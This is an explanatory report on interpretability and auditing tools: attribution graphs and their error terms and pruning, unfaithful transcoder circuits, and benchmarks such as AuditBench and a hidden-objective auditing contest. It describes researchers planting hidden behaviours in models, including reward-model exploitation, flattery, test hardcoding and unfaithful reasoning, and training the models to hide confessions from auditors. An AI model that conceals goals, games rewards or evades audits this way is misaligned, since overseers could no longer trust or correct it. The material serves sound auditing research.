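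Next, the software runs the original model on the prompt and copies its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Holding these patterns and some scaling factors fixed makes the links between latents linear, and so easy to calculate. But the graph can show only what information moved between tokens, not why the model moved it.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a latent that was active just after "(B)", but it didn't show how the model determined that 1945 was right, because that step happened in the attention patterns.

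The software adds an error term wherever a transcoder's estimate differs from the real MLP output. These error terms and the fixed attention patterns guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the copy to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

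An error node has no incoming arrows, so tracing a path backward stops when it reaches one. In one of Anthropic's examples, a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals asked Claude for malware, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Safety reviewers may run into this problem often, because many of the prompts they study are just as unlike the transcoders' training data.

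The software then calculates the arrows. For a source latent s and a target latent t:

`Aₛₜ = aₛ wₛₜ`

Here aₛ is the source's strength on this prompt, and wₛₜ is the amount each unit of that strength adds to the target's input through the fixed attention patterns and the direct connections between layers. The arrows entering a latent add up to its total input, and the latent is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

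By default the graph includes only active latents, so it can't show that the model did something because a latent was switched off. Anthropic found this kind of mechanism in Claude, where latents for familiar people suppress latents that represent being unable to answer. To see it, the researchers had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the software prunes the graph. It takes the absolute value of each arrow's weight, rescales the weights entering each node to add up to 1, and adds up each node's influence on the output over every path. It keeps the most influential nodes up to a threshold, then prunes the arrows in a similar way. Because the software uses absolute values, two arrows that cancel each other out can both look important.

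Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs manageable. For one prompt about an invented acronym, the default threshold of 80% left 55 nodes and a threshold of 95% left 236. The completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the remaining nodes account for, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger one.

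Finally, a person groups similar latents into "supernodes". In another acronym example, three latents responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered every case. People grouping latents by hand can see the similarities they hope to find. The group for Michael Jordan included a latent that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to Jordan. The researchers also left parts they considered necessary but boring out of the paper's simplified diagrams, and did not measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain.

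### A graph with three latents

A small example with invented numbers shows how pruning and error terms can affect a conclusion. A user writes "I think it's Austin. The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answers "Austin". A reviewer wants to know whether the user's suggestion affected the answer.

The graph has one error node and three latents: one for Texas, one for a suggestion from the user, and one that promotes the word "Austin". The "Austin" latent receives 6 units of input from the Texas latent, 1 from the suggestion latent and 3 from the error node. The output receives 8 units from the "Austin" latent and 2 from the error node. For simplicity, the ranking leaves out the input tokens.

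| Node | Calculation | Influence on the output | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Austin" latent | 8/10 | 0.80 | 44% |
| Texas latent | 0.80 × 6/10 | 0.48 | 71% |
| Error node | 2/10 + 0.80 × 3/10 | 0.44 | 96% |
| Suggestion latent | 0.80 × 1/10 | 0.08 | 100% |

If the software adds nodes until they account for at least 80% of the total, it keeps the top three and drops the suggestion latent. The reviewer then sees a path from Texas to Austin and may conclude that the model ignored the user.

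But if the "Austin" latent is active only when its input exceeds 9.5, removing the suggestion would switch it off, because its input would fall from 10 to 9. The output would then lose 8 of its 10 units of support, so the weakest path in the graph may have determined the answer.

The error node also limits the claim. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced through the latents back to the prompt, which here is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. The other 0.44 starts at the error node. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) recalculate this score after pruning by moving each deleted latent's contribution into the error node. The error node then supplies 4 of the 10 units entering the "Austin" latent, which raises the error node's influence to 0.52 and lowers the replacement score to 0.48.

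The reviewer can still conclude that a Texas latent contributed to the answer, but not that the suggestion had no effect, because the deleted latent carried some of the suggestion and the error node might carry more.

Errors of this size are realistic. On one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with single-layer transcoders.

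### How often the graphs are informative

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic write that they chose case studies in which attention was not central, and that in many other cases their graphs were "essentially useless" because they left out attention. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's work, reports that only about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight. If that rate holds for outside users, a reviewer who traces 40 prompts should expect about ten useful graphs, which may not be typical of the 40.

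The links in a graph carry information about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later latents. The graphs' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean all the effects were in the right order. That is good enough for deciding what to test next, though some links will be misleading.

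A claim that one latent affects another a few layers later deserves more trust than a claim about a chain that runs through most of the model. When the researchers made the same change in the copy and in the original, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* is the broadest test of the method so far. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode (the group behind Neuronpedia) wrote it in August 2025. EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own software for making the graphs, so the results didn't all depend on Anthropic's code.

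The groups reproduced many of the original findings on small open-weight models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma 2 2B first activated latents for Texas and then latents that promote "Austin". The graph also contained shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. This reasoning is simple, and Lindsey and colleagues admit that the behaviours in small models are often less exciting than those in Claude.

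Other research had suggested that language models represent numbers on a helix, a kind of spiral, and add them with something like trigonometry, but the graphs showed a collection of latents for particular combinations of inputs instead. Lindsey and colleagues think that transcoders "shatter" such geometric structures because training rewards keeping the information but not preserving its shape. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not, by itself, the general method for addition. In many cases there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

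Lin (2025) reports in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that four teams compared eleven transcoder designs. Cross-layer transcoders generally got better replacement scores than single-layer ones with the same number of parameters, although the gap wasn't dramatic.

Judging transcoders by how well they imitate the model can be misleading. In one case, additional training on GPT-2 brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, reducing a standard measure of the difference from 0.33 to 0.20. But its graphs explained slightly less, with the replacement score falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

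The review isn't fully independent, since several contributors had invented the method or written the library. But it let outside groups help judge the method, and they published its failures as well as its successes.

### Can a transcoder learn the wrong circuit?

A transcoder can reproduce a block's output while computing it differently from the block, just as two sorting algorithms can return the same list. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that training pushes cross-layer transcoders towards this. They can collapse several steps of a computation into one, so the graph leaves out the steps in between.

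In a LessWrong post with the same title, the researchers describe building a tiny model whose workings they knew exactly. It takes four true-or-false inputs and outputs "true" if exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the results. The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs.

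With enough pressure to use few latents, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any latents in the second one. It had learned a lookup table of eight latents in the first layer, four of which matched the four input combinations that make the answer true. In the original model, the second layer depends on the first layer's results, and cutting that connection breaks the model. A graph made with this transcoder would show the answer coming directly from the inputs.

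The penalty on active latents creates this incentive, because once an early latent is active, writing to later layers as well adds very little to the penalty. Some versions also penalise the length of the vector a latent writes, but they use the combined length over all layers. This is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths, so a latent that writes equally to 16 layers has a combined length only 4 times that of a latent that writes the same amount to one. Activating a separate latent in each layer would usually add more to the penalty.

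To see if the same thing happens in real models, the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 under matched conditions. The first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while the single-layer version had similar numbers throughout. They also traced a few dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. Almost all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in the single-layer graphs it built up steadily.

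The GPT-2 comparison is more convincing than the Gemma one. Hanna and Piotrowski made the cross-layer transcoders for Gemma and DeepMind made the single-layer ones, so differences in training might explain part of the gap. Researchers don't know the true circuit in either model, so these comparisons are indirect evidence that steps are missing.

One reader of the post reasonably objected that if a transcoder predicts the model's behaviour correctly even on unfamiliar inputs, it doesn't matter much whether it takes the same steps as the model. Georg Lange, a co-author, replied that unfamiliar inputs would be a useful test, but that the tool is meant to show how the model solved the task.

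A circuit graph that misses a step is probably good enough for a reviewer who wants to know which words in a prompt affected the answer, but not for one who wants to know whether the model worked out the answer or recalled it. The transcoder may have replaced the model's intermediate steps with recall.

Anthropic's own researchers had noticed this risk. In a graph about Copenhagen and Denmark made with single-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues saw latents for the two places reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph did not show this, and they wrote that if the original model also has this reinforcement, the cross-layer version is unfaithful to it. They still preferred cross-layer transcoders because the graphs were much simpler, with an average path from input to output of 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for single-layer transcoders.

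Single-layer transcoders have a related weakness. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an Anthropic note presented as very preliminary, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a model that only computes absolute values. When one example made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a latent for it, although the model processed that example the same way as any other. A reviewer who saw this latent might conclude that the model had memorised the example, when only the transcoder had.

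Olah removed the memorised latent by adding a penalty for responding differently from the original model to small changes in the input. It is still unknown whether this works on a full-sized language model. A commenter on the LessWrong post tried to address the cross-layer problem by penalising the length in each layer separately on Qwen 3 models, but saw little change in how the active latents were distributed.

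### Later changes to the software

Version 0.2.0 of circuit-tracer, released in August 2025, added support for cross-layer transcoders. Lin's newsletter announced the release along with sets of cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and a training library from EleutherAI for groups with few processors. Neuronpedia also began letting users change latents directly in a graph.

A more important change came in April 2026, when Neuronpedia added graphs that include attention, as Lin and colleagues report. The OpenMOSS team developed them for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs break attention into its own sparse latents, shown as triangles. For each one, the user can see which pairs of latents made the model attend from one token to another. The World War II example lacked this information. However, the attention latents are also a trained approximation, so they need the same checks as the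 transcoders. At launch, Neuronpedia offered them for only one small model.

The same update let circuit-tracer load latents from the user's own computer and added support for transcoders that Zhao and colleagues at Meta had trained with a different activation rule. These changes make it easier to repeat an analysis with someone else's transcoders. They don't change how people train cross-layer transcoders, so the incentive to skip steps remains.

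### Which models outsiders can trace

The available tools strongly influence what people trace. Neuronpedia's graph generator supported only Gemma 2 2B at launch, and users had made almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). The site added Qwen3-4B in August, but at first users could not change latents, and prompts were limited to 64 tokens, too few for an agent's long transcript.

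Google DeepMind's cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 are available only up to the 1-billion-parameter model, so anyone who uses them has to study a behaviour that a very small model can show, such as completing an acronym or recalling a fact. Planning a long task or deceiving a user over many steps is much harder to study at that size.

Researchers can partly get around this by training the behaviour into the small model. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while inventing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. It scored 98% with hints and 38% without. They then used DeepMind's cross-layer transcoders to look for unusual activity in it. A model this small also takes little compute to train, so they may not have chosen it for the available transcoders. But the result concerns a behaviour the researchers trained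 in, and larger models might develop it differently.

Outsiders can train a cross-layer transcoder for a somewhat larger model if they have the money. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training on one H100 processor would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B, which many university groups could afford, and 3,844 hours, or more than five months, for Gemma 2 9B.

DeepMind's single-layer transcoders cover the larger Gemma 3 models, and its list of open problems includes how the 4-billion-parameter model does addition. Researchers can therefore trace these larger models even though they lack cross-layer transcoders. The graphs will be longer and the error terms probably larger, but there is less risk that the transcoder has skipped a step. Given the evidence on unfaithful circuits, a reviewer interested in multi-step reasoning might prefer single-layer graphs even for models that have both kinds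 of transcoder.

The larger problem is probably that some questions go unasked. If most people learn the method on short prompts to small models, they will get good at explaining how models handle capitals and acronyms, but reviewers will have few worked examples to follow when they need to explain a long, deceptive transcript. There is too little evidence to say how strong this effect is.

### What to check before relying on a graph

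A reviewer should start with the error terms, because they show how much of the computation the graph covers. Any write-up should include the replacement score before and after pruning, along with the pruning threshold. There is no accepted cut-off for a good score, and the location of the errors matters as much as their total. An error node on an irrelevant word may be harmless, but one between the question and the latent that supposedly produces the answer leaves a gap in the claimed path. Rebuilding the graph at 95% instead of 80% takes little effort and shows whether the lower threshold removed a path relevant to the claim.

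The next check is to intervene in the original model. In Lin's example from the Dallas graph, suppressing the latents for "capital" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Texas", and suppressing the latents for "Texas" changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a latent for California produced "Sacramento". These results fit a chain from Dallas to Texas to the state's capital, and Lin calls them strong evidence but not proof.

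If attention stays fixed, suppressing a latent will nearly always reduce the latents it has a direct arrow to, because the software calculated those arrows from the same connections. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and recommend measuring indirect effects. If the graph shows A activating B and B activating C, the useful test is to suppress A and measure both C and the model's answer. The reviewer should also repeat the test with attention free to change, since Anthropic kept it fixed in its own interventions.

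Writing down the expected result before intervening helps, because someone who tries enough strengths and layers will eventually get an answer to change. Anthropic's researchers often had to push latents to negative multiples of their original strength to change an answer, and they usually reported the layer range with the largest effect. Predictions can also be informative when they fail. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the final 6 in 36 + 59, Claude answered 98, as if it were adding 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91.

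A reviewer who suspects that a cross-layer transcoder has skipped a step can test for it. If a graph shows an early latent writing to two MLP blocks, it implies that the later block doesn't depend on the earlier block's output. The reviewer can replace the earlier block's contribution to the later block's input with one recorded from a similar prompt. If the later block's output changes in a way that alters the answer, the graph omits a real step. The reviewer also needs a few unrelated prompts for comparison, because this replacement can disturb a model for many reasons.

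The last check is to rebuild the graph with different transcoders. Gemma 2 2B is the best model for this, because reviewers can compare Hanna and Piotrowski's cross-layer set with DeepMind's single-layer one. The latents won't match one to one, so reviewers should compare the claims drawn from each graph. If both graphs contain a Texas step and suppressing it has the same effect in both, the step probably doesn't result from how one set was trained.

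DeepMind released cross-layer transcoders trained with extra random seeds for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Comparing graphs across seeds helps catch results that arose by chance in one training run, but it can miss skipped steps in the computation, because training encourages them under every seed. The single-layer transcoders with extra seeds cover too few layers for a full graph, so a reviewer can instead compare transcoders of different widths or sparsities.

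Graphs made with any of these transcoder sets still use attention patterns copied from the same run of the model. If the model answers a question by attending to the right option, two graphs can match completely and both leave out how the model chose that option.

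## Choosing datasets and test models with known answers

A result can be wrong even if it stays the same when researchers rebuild the graph with different transcoders. To measure how often a tool detects real problems, researchers need cases with known answers. AI developers supply many of these cases, so their idea of what a problem looks like can affect which tools appear to work.

### How researchers make a case with a known answer

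The simplest test with known answers uses a labelled dataset. For instance, researchers can collect harmful and harmless requests and measure how well a tool separates them. Such a dataset can mislead even if every label is correct. DeepMind found this in its study of harmful intent, where only the harmless prompts included questions.

Labelled prompts can't show whether a tool would find a behaviour that a model hides, so researchers also use models with planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from Anthropic, its fellowship programme, MATS and the University of Freiburg made 56 such models.

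The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. The first was to have a Claude model act out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, then train Llama on these and 3,000 ordinary conversations. The second was to train Llama on 40,000 invented documents reporting that a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour in tests, then tell Llama that it was PRISM-4.

The models often admitted to the behaviour when asked. The researchers therefore collected conversations in which a model playing PRISM-4 confessed, had a language model rewrite the replies without the confession, and trained on the rewritten versions. Half of the 56 models got only this training, while the rest got a stronger kind, called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions.

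The makers' own ideas about misbehaviour shape every step. Their list of 14 behaviours includes secretly favouring Russia's interests, inventing citations about AI safety, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. It also includes flattering users in a "sensible and appropriate way", which many people wouldn't call misbehaviour. It omits racial bias and leaking private data. These are reasonable choices for people who work on AI alignment, but a tool could find all of the listed behaviours and still be useless to a reviewer worried about discrimination in lending. Claude's demonstrations also define what each behaviour looks like in practice.

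The definition of success also matters. In AuditBench, an AI agent investigates a model and submits ten guesses about its planted behaviour. The agent succeeds if a language model judges that any guess matches that behaviour, even if the other nine are wrong. This is fine for generating leads, since a person can follow up ten of them, but it is far too lenient for a reviewer who has to say publicly what is wrong with a model.

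### Anthropic's 2025 auditing exercise

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reported a contest to see whether people could uncover a model's hidden objective. Anthropic later used the same kind of model for its NLA benchmark. In training, the model was rewarded for exploiting 47 of the 52 reward-model biases described in invented documents, but it also exploited the other five and new biases described in its prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

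One group trained the model and kept its objective secret from four teams of auditors. A team passed if it traced the model's odd behaviour to reward-model biases and listed more than 90% of them. The hard part was discovering that the model had learned about these biases, and the hours below are the time each team took to do that.

| Team | Access | SAEs | Hours elapsed | Total researcher-hours | Result |
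|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Allowed | 1.5 | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Allowed | 11 | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Not allowed | 6 | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Sending prompts only | None | 14+ | 70+ | Failed |

Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, had the access that outsiders usually have to a commercial model and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which were about 450 (0.01%) of the 4.5 million texts in a sample. Team 3 succeeded without using the weights, so access to training data probably explains the three teams' success. Marks and colleagues believe the task was possible without the data, but the contest had only four teams, of different sizes, so it can't show how much each kind of access helps.

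The fastest success came from a feature dictionary. One auditor gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", inspected almost 200 of the most active latents, and found one for reward-model biases. The texts that activated this latent led the auditor directly to the invented documents. The auditor, in New York, finished before most of the team's California members had woken up, so Anthropic split the team into Teams 1 and 2.

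Marks and colleagues then found a reason to doubt their own result. They used a small open-source model to rank the training texts by how similar they were in meaning to the auditor's sentence, and one of the invented documents came 20th. This search didn't use the audited model, so the SAE might merely have matched one text about AI behaviour with others.

In further tests, the SAE found things that the text search missed. Latents for the biases were active on transcripts that only showed the behaviour, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate. They were also active on the marker that opens the model's replies. Of the 83 latents active on that marker in more than 90% of ordinary chats, two represented reward-model biases. This is decent evidence that the SAE revealed something about the model, but the researchers already knew the answer when they ran these tests, and an auditor might not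 have thought to run them.

Anthropic also trained its SAEs on the contest's data, including the invented documents, so the SAEs had a chance to learn latents for exactly what the teams were looking for. Released SAEs will rarely have this advantage, because their builders usually train them before anyone plants the behaviour.

Outsiders couldn't study the original model, but in December 2025 Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open version with its datasets (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*).

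### What AuditBench found

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 Anthropic post, points out that people vary in skill and can't retake a test once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. The agent can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it has one extra tool. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of more than 11,600 investigations.

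The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. This tool makes the model continue plain text with no chat formatting, which gets around some of the training to keep the behaviour secret. A second language model writes varied prompts for it. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the technique didn't help, partly because the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs.

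SAEs made little difference on any type of model. A steering method meant to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed the false leads. The agent also did slightly worse with Petri, Anthropic's own automated tester, succeeding 30.9% of the time. The publication of these unfavorable results is evidence that the benchmark was not designed to flatter its developer's tools.

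The SAEs did help in one case. The agent identified a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. But it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs with each of three other tools, and this model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the case may overstate how well the tools work.

In another case, the agent didn't use a good clue from the SAEs. The model's planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAEs returned a latent whose label related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A person might have followed the clue, so AuditBench's figures measure how well a tool works when one particular agent uses it.

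The training method mattered at least as much as the tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the basic training against confessing, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with KTO. On this harder group, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that use a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group but lowered it by almost 4 points on models trained with KTO. Whether interpretability appears to help therefore depends on which models are tested.

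### The traces that fine-tuning leaves

Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than behaviours that arise naturally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, provide the most direct evidence for this. They ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through a planted-behaviour model and through the same model before its fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the two activations in a middle layer:

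`δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)`

Here hⱼ is the original model's activation at token j, and h′ⱼ is the fine-tuned model's.

When the researchers converted this average into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning, even though the web text was about other things. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles one topic, the average would have contained little about that topic. The researchers also added a multiple of the average to the model's activations while it answered ordinary prompts. One model had learned to express a love of cats from training data made up entirely of lists of numbers. With the average added, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

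Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5. With at most five questions, the agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models with planted behaviours. An agent without the results did so for 39%, with up to 50 questions. Broad chat training, by contrast, left little or no detectable trace.

The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by biasing every one towards cakes, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the original model's activation. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tried, as expected if the bias had been helping. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in two of the three.

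A tool can pass a test without detecting the planted behaviour. Suppose researchers give a model a secret preference for one political party by training it on 40,000 documents about that party. A tool that shows only that the model leans towards the party as a topic, not that it prefers the party, would still help an agent guess the answer. If the same preference had come from millions of varied conversations, the model might have no constant lean towards the topic, and the tool might find nothing.

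AuditBench may have this problem to some extent. All the documents for a behaviour describe PRISM-4 showing it, whereas the conversations include one ordinary chat for every demonstration. Tools that use a model's internals did better on the document-trained models. But the best prompting tool also had a success rate of up to 86.6% on these models, so traces in the activations can't be the whole explanation. A model trained on descriptions of its own behaviour may be more likely to repeat them.

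Mixing ordinary web text into the training data was the most effective remedy. One web text for every ten fine-tuning documents already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents' average grades were no longer higher than the level for naming the general subject. However, mixing in web text can also weaken the planted belief, as it did most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer documents had the same drawback, and suppressing the relevant concepts during fine-tuning helped only a little. Minder and colleagues recommend using as much unrelated text as possible without losing the planted behaviour, and say there may be other artefacts they haven't found.

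### A benchmark built mostly at universities

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, April 2025) mostly tests methods on things that models already do, such as two-digit addition and multiple-choice questions, rather than on planted behaviour. Most of the team worked at universities, including Boston University, the Technion and Northeastern. One of the three leaders worked at Ai2, a non-profit that trains its own language models, but nobody listed a commercial developer as an employer. Funding came partly from Google, OpenAI and Apple. The team also included Michael Hanna, who later co-wrote circuit-tracer.

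MIB pairs each prompt with an altered version. One half of the benchmark uses these pairs to test methods for finding circuits. The researchers keep the proposed circuit, replace everything else in the model with values from the altered prompt, and measure how much of the original behaviour remains:

`faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))`

Here m measures the model's preference between the answers to the two prompts, C is the circuit, N is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit produces the same preference as the whole model. The researchers repeat the measurement at ten circuit sizes, so a method's result doesn't depend on one convenient size. They also trained one model to use a circuit they had specified. The best method scored 0.81 at recovering the circuit's connections, where 1 is perfect, and random choice scored 0.44.

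The other half tests whether a method can isolate a variable that the model might use, such as the carried 1 in an addition. For 17 + 25, the researchers replace the part of the activation that they think holds the carry with the same part from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If they have found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

Mueller and colleagues used this half to test Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B and Llama Scope on Llama 3.1 8B. They picked out the useful latents using training examples, and did the same with the raw numbers in the activation, which they call neurons. They also tested distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns new directions for each variable from those examples. The table gives some of the success rates, averaged over layers.

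| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer to a science question | Gemma 2 2B | 76% | 63% | 54% |
| Position of the right answer to a science question | Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 69% | 55% |
| Continent of a city | Gemma 2 2B | 75% | 66% | 64% |
| Continent of a city | Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| Carried 1 in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 47% | 38% |

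DAS predictably performed best, since only DAS learned its directions from the variable it had to find. SAE latents were generally no better than neurons, which is the more useful comparison. For locating a known concept, neurons are the better starting point because they don't require a dictionary.

MIB's answers are less certain than they look. In its addition task, the researchers know the correct sum, but they only assume that the model carries a 1 to compute it. No method did better than chance at finding the carry variable in Gemma, and Mueller and colleagues accept that it may not exist. This is quite plausible, because attribution graphs of addition showed latents for particular combinations of inputs.

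MIB also can't show whether a tool would alert a reviewer to something unexpected, because someone has to name the variable in advance. AuditBench does test this, but with artificial behaviours. SAEs did poorly on both benchmarks, and they came from three different builders (DeepMind, OpenMOSS and Goodfire), so the result is unlikely to be due to one bad SAE or one team's choice of misbehaviours to test.

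### How to choose a set of cases

A reviewer should include some cases that the tool's builder didn't write. Reviewers can easily overlook that cases from different studies share an origin. Samuel Marks worked on the 2025 exercise, its open replication and AuditBench, and 20 of the 33 models in Minder and colleagues' study were made with a document-training method from Anthropic. Combining these sources gives a reviewer more cases, but they are less varied than they would be if the sources were independent. The most useful addition is probably a small open-weight model with a planted behaviour from the reviewer's own field, such as playing down the side effects of one company's drugs.

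The reviewer should also plant each behaviour in more than one way, with unrelated text mixed in, and report the results for each kind of training separately. In AuditBench, the average success rate for the hardest group was less than half that for the easiest, and a single overall figure would have hidden this difference.

Some cases should stay hidden from anyone who builds or tunes the tool. AuditBench's 14 behaviours are now public. An agent with the list could submit ten of them at random, without investigating the model, and succeed 71% of the time, which is higher than any tool's overall score in the study. MIB has a private test set that users can access only by submitting their results for scoring. A small group could ask a colleague to train a few models and reveal the answers only after the review.

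Testing a tool on a few models with hidden behaviours won't give a precise estimate of its success rate. A tool that finds only 55% of such behaviours would still find five out of five about 5% of the time. Investigating the same model 16 times shows how much luck affects an investigation, but it doesn't test the tool on any new behaviours.

Tests can easily leave out false alarms. AuditBench doesn't measure them, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the scoring ignores wrong guesses. Suppose 1 model in 50 has a hidden problem, and a tool flags 58% of those models and 10% of ordinary ones. Among 1,000 models, it would flag about 12 of the 20 with a problem and 98 of the 980 without one, so only about 11% of its alarms would be real.

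The ordinary models should include the original model and copies fine-tuned in the same way on something harmless, such as gardening advice. If the tool flags the gardening models, it is probably detecting the fine-tuning itself. Someone still has to check what the tool flags, because an ordinary model can have real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks Llama already had, so some of the guesses that didn't match a planted behaviour may have been correct.

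## Deciding whether a finding applies to the model under review

Testing a tool on models with planted behaviours shows how well it works on those models. The model under review is usually a different one, and its developer often keeps the weights private. Released dictionaries fit only particular open-weight models, so there may be no public dictionary for the model under review.

The claims a reviewer can fairly make depend on what they could examine. Most outsiders study an open model and ask whether the result holds more widely. For a closed model, they can read the developer's findings. Since autumn 2026, a few evaluators have also worked inside the companies.

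### Generalising from an open model

Because training a new dictionary is expensive, researchers often apply an existing one to a modified copy of the model it was trained on. The copy may be chat-trained, fine-tuned, or compressed to make it cheaper to run.

The evidence on chat training from Kissane and colleagues is fairly encouraging. In a small Qwen model, an SAE's training text mattered more for capturing refusal than whether the SAE was trained on the base or the chat model. But this evidence covers only one direction in one model, and DeepMind still gave the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries extra training for the chat models.

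The effect of fine-tuning is harder to judge because the usual reconstruction score may not reveal a problem. In Chopra's fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, the dictionary's latents changed far more than the raw activations did, but this doesn't show whether the dictionary represented the change correctly.

Suppose fine-tuning leaves an activation's length unchanged, and its cosine similarity with the original is 0.99. The squared length of the change is then only 2% of the activation's squared length (2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02). If a dictionary left 13% of the squared length unexplained before fine-tuning and captured none of the change, it would leave about 15% unexplained afterwards. A reviewer could easily dismiss that difference, even though the dictionary had missed the entire change they were looking for.

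It is better to measure the change directly:

`share captured = 1 − ‖(h′ − h) − (ĥ′ − ĥ)‖² / ‖h′ − h‖²`

Here h and h′ are the activations on the same token before and after fine-tuning, and ĥ and ĥ′ are the dictionary's reconstructions of them. The reviewer sums the top and bottom of the fraction separately over many tokens, then divides. A result near 1 means the dictionary reproduces what fine-tuning changed, and a result near 0 or below means it doesn't. The calculation requires both versions of the model but no new training.

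Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) directly tested the effect of compression in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*. They pruned Gemma 2 2B by deleting half the weights in its attention and MLP blocks, choosing those with the smallest values and the weakest inputs. They then compared DeepMind's SAEs for layer 12 with new ones they trained on the pruned model.

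| Activation at layer 12 | Variance explained, DeepMind's SAE | Variance explained, new SAE | Unexplained variance, DeepMind's ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the whole layer | 86.7% | 88.3% | 1.14 |
| Output of attention | 80.2% | 85.9% | 1.40 |
| Output of the MLP | 63.1% | 75.0% | 1.48 |

For the output of the whole layer, the old SAE did almost as well as the new one. The MLP row is doubtful because the conditions probably differed between the two tests. The pruned model's prediction loss with no SAE in place should be identical in both, but it was 5.056 in one and 3.125 in the other.

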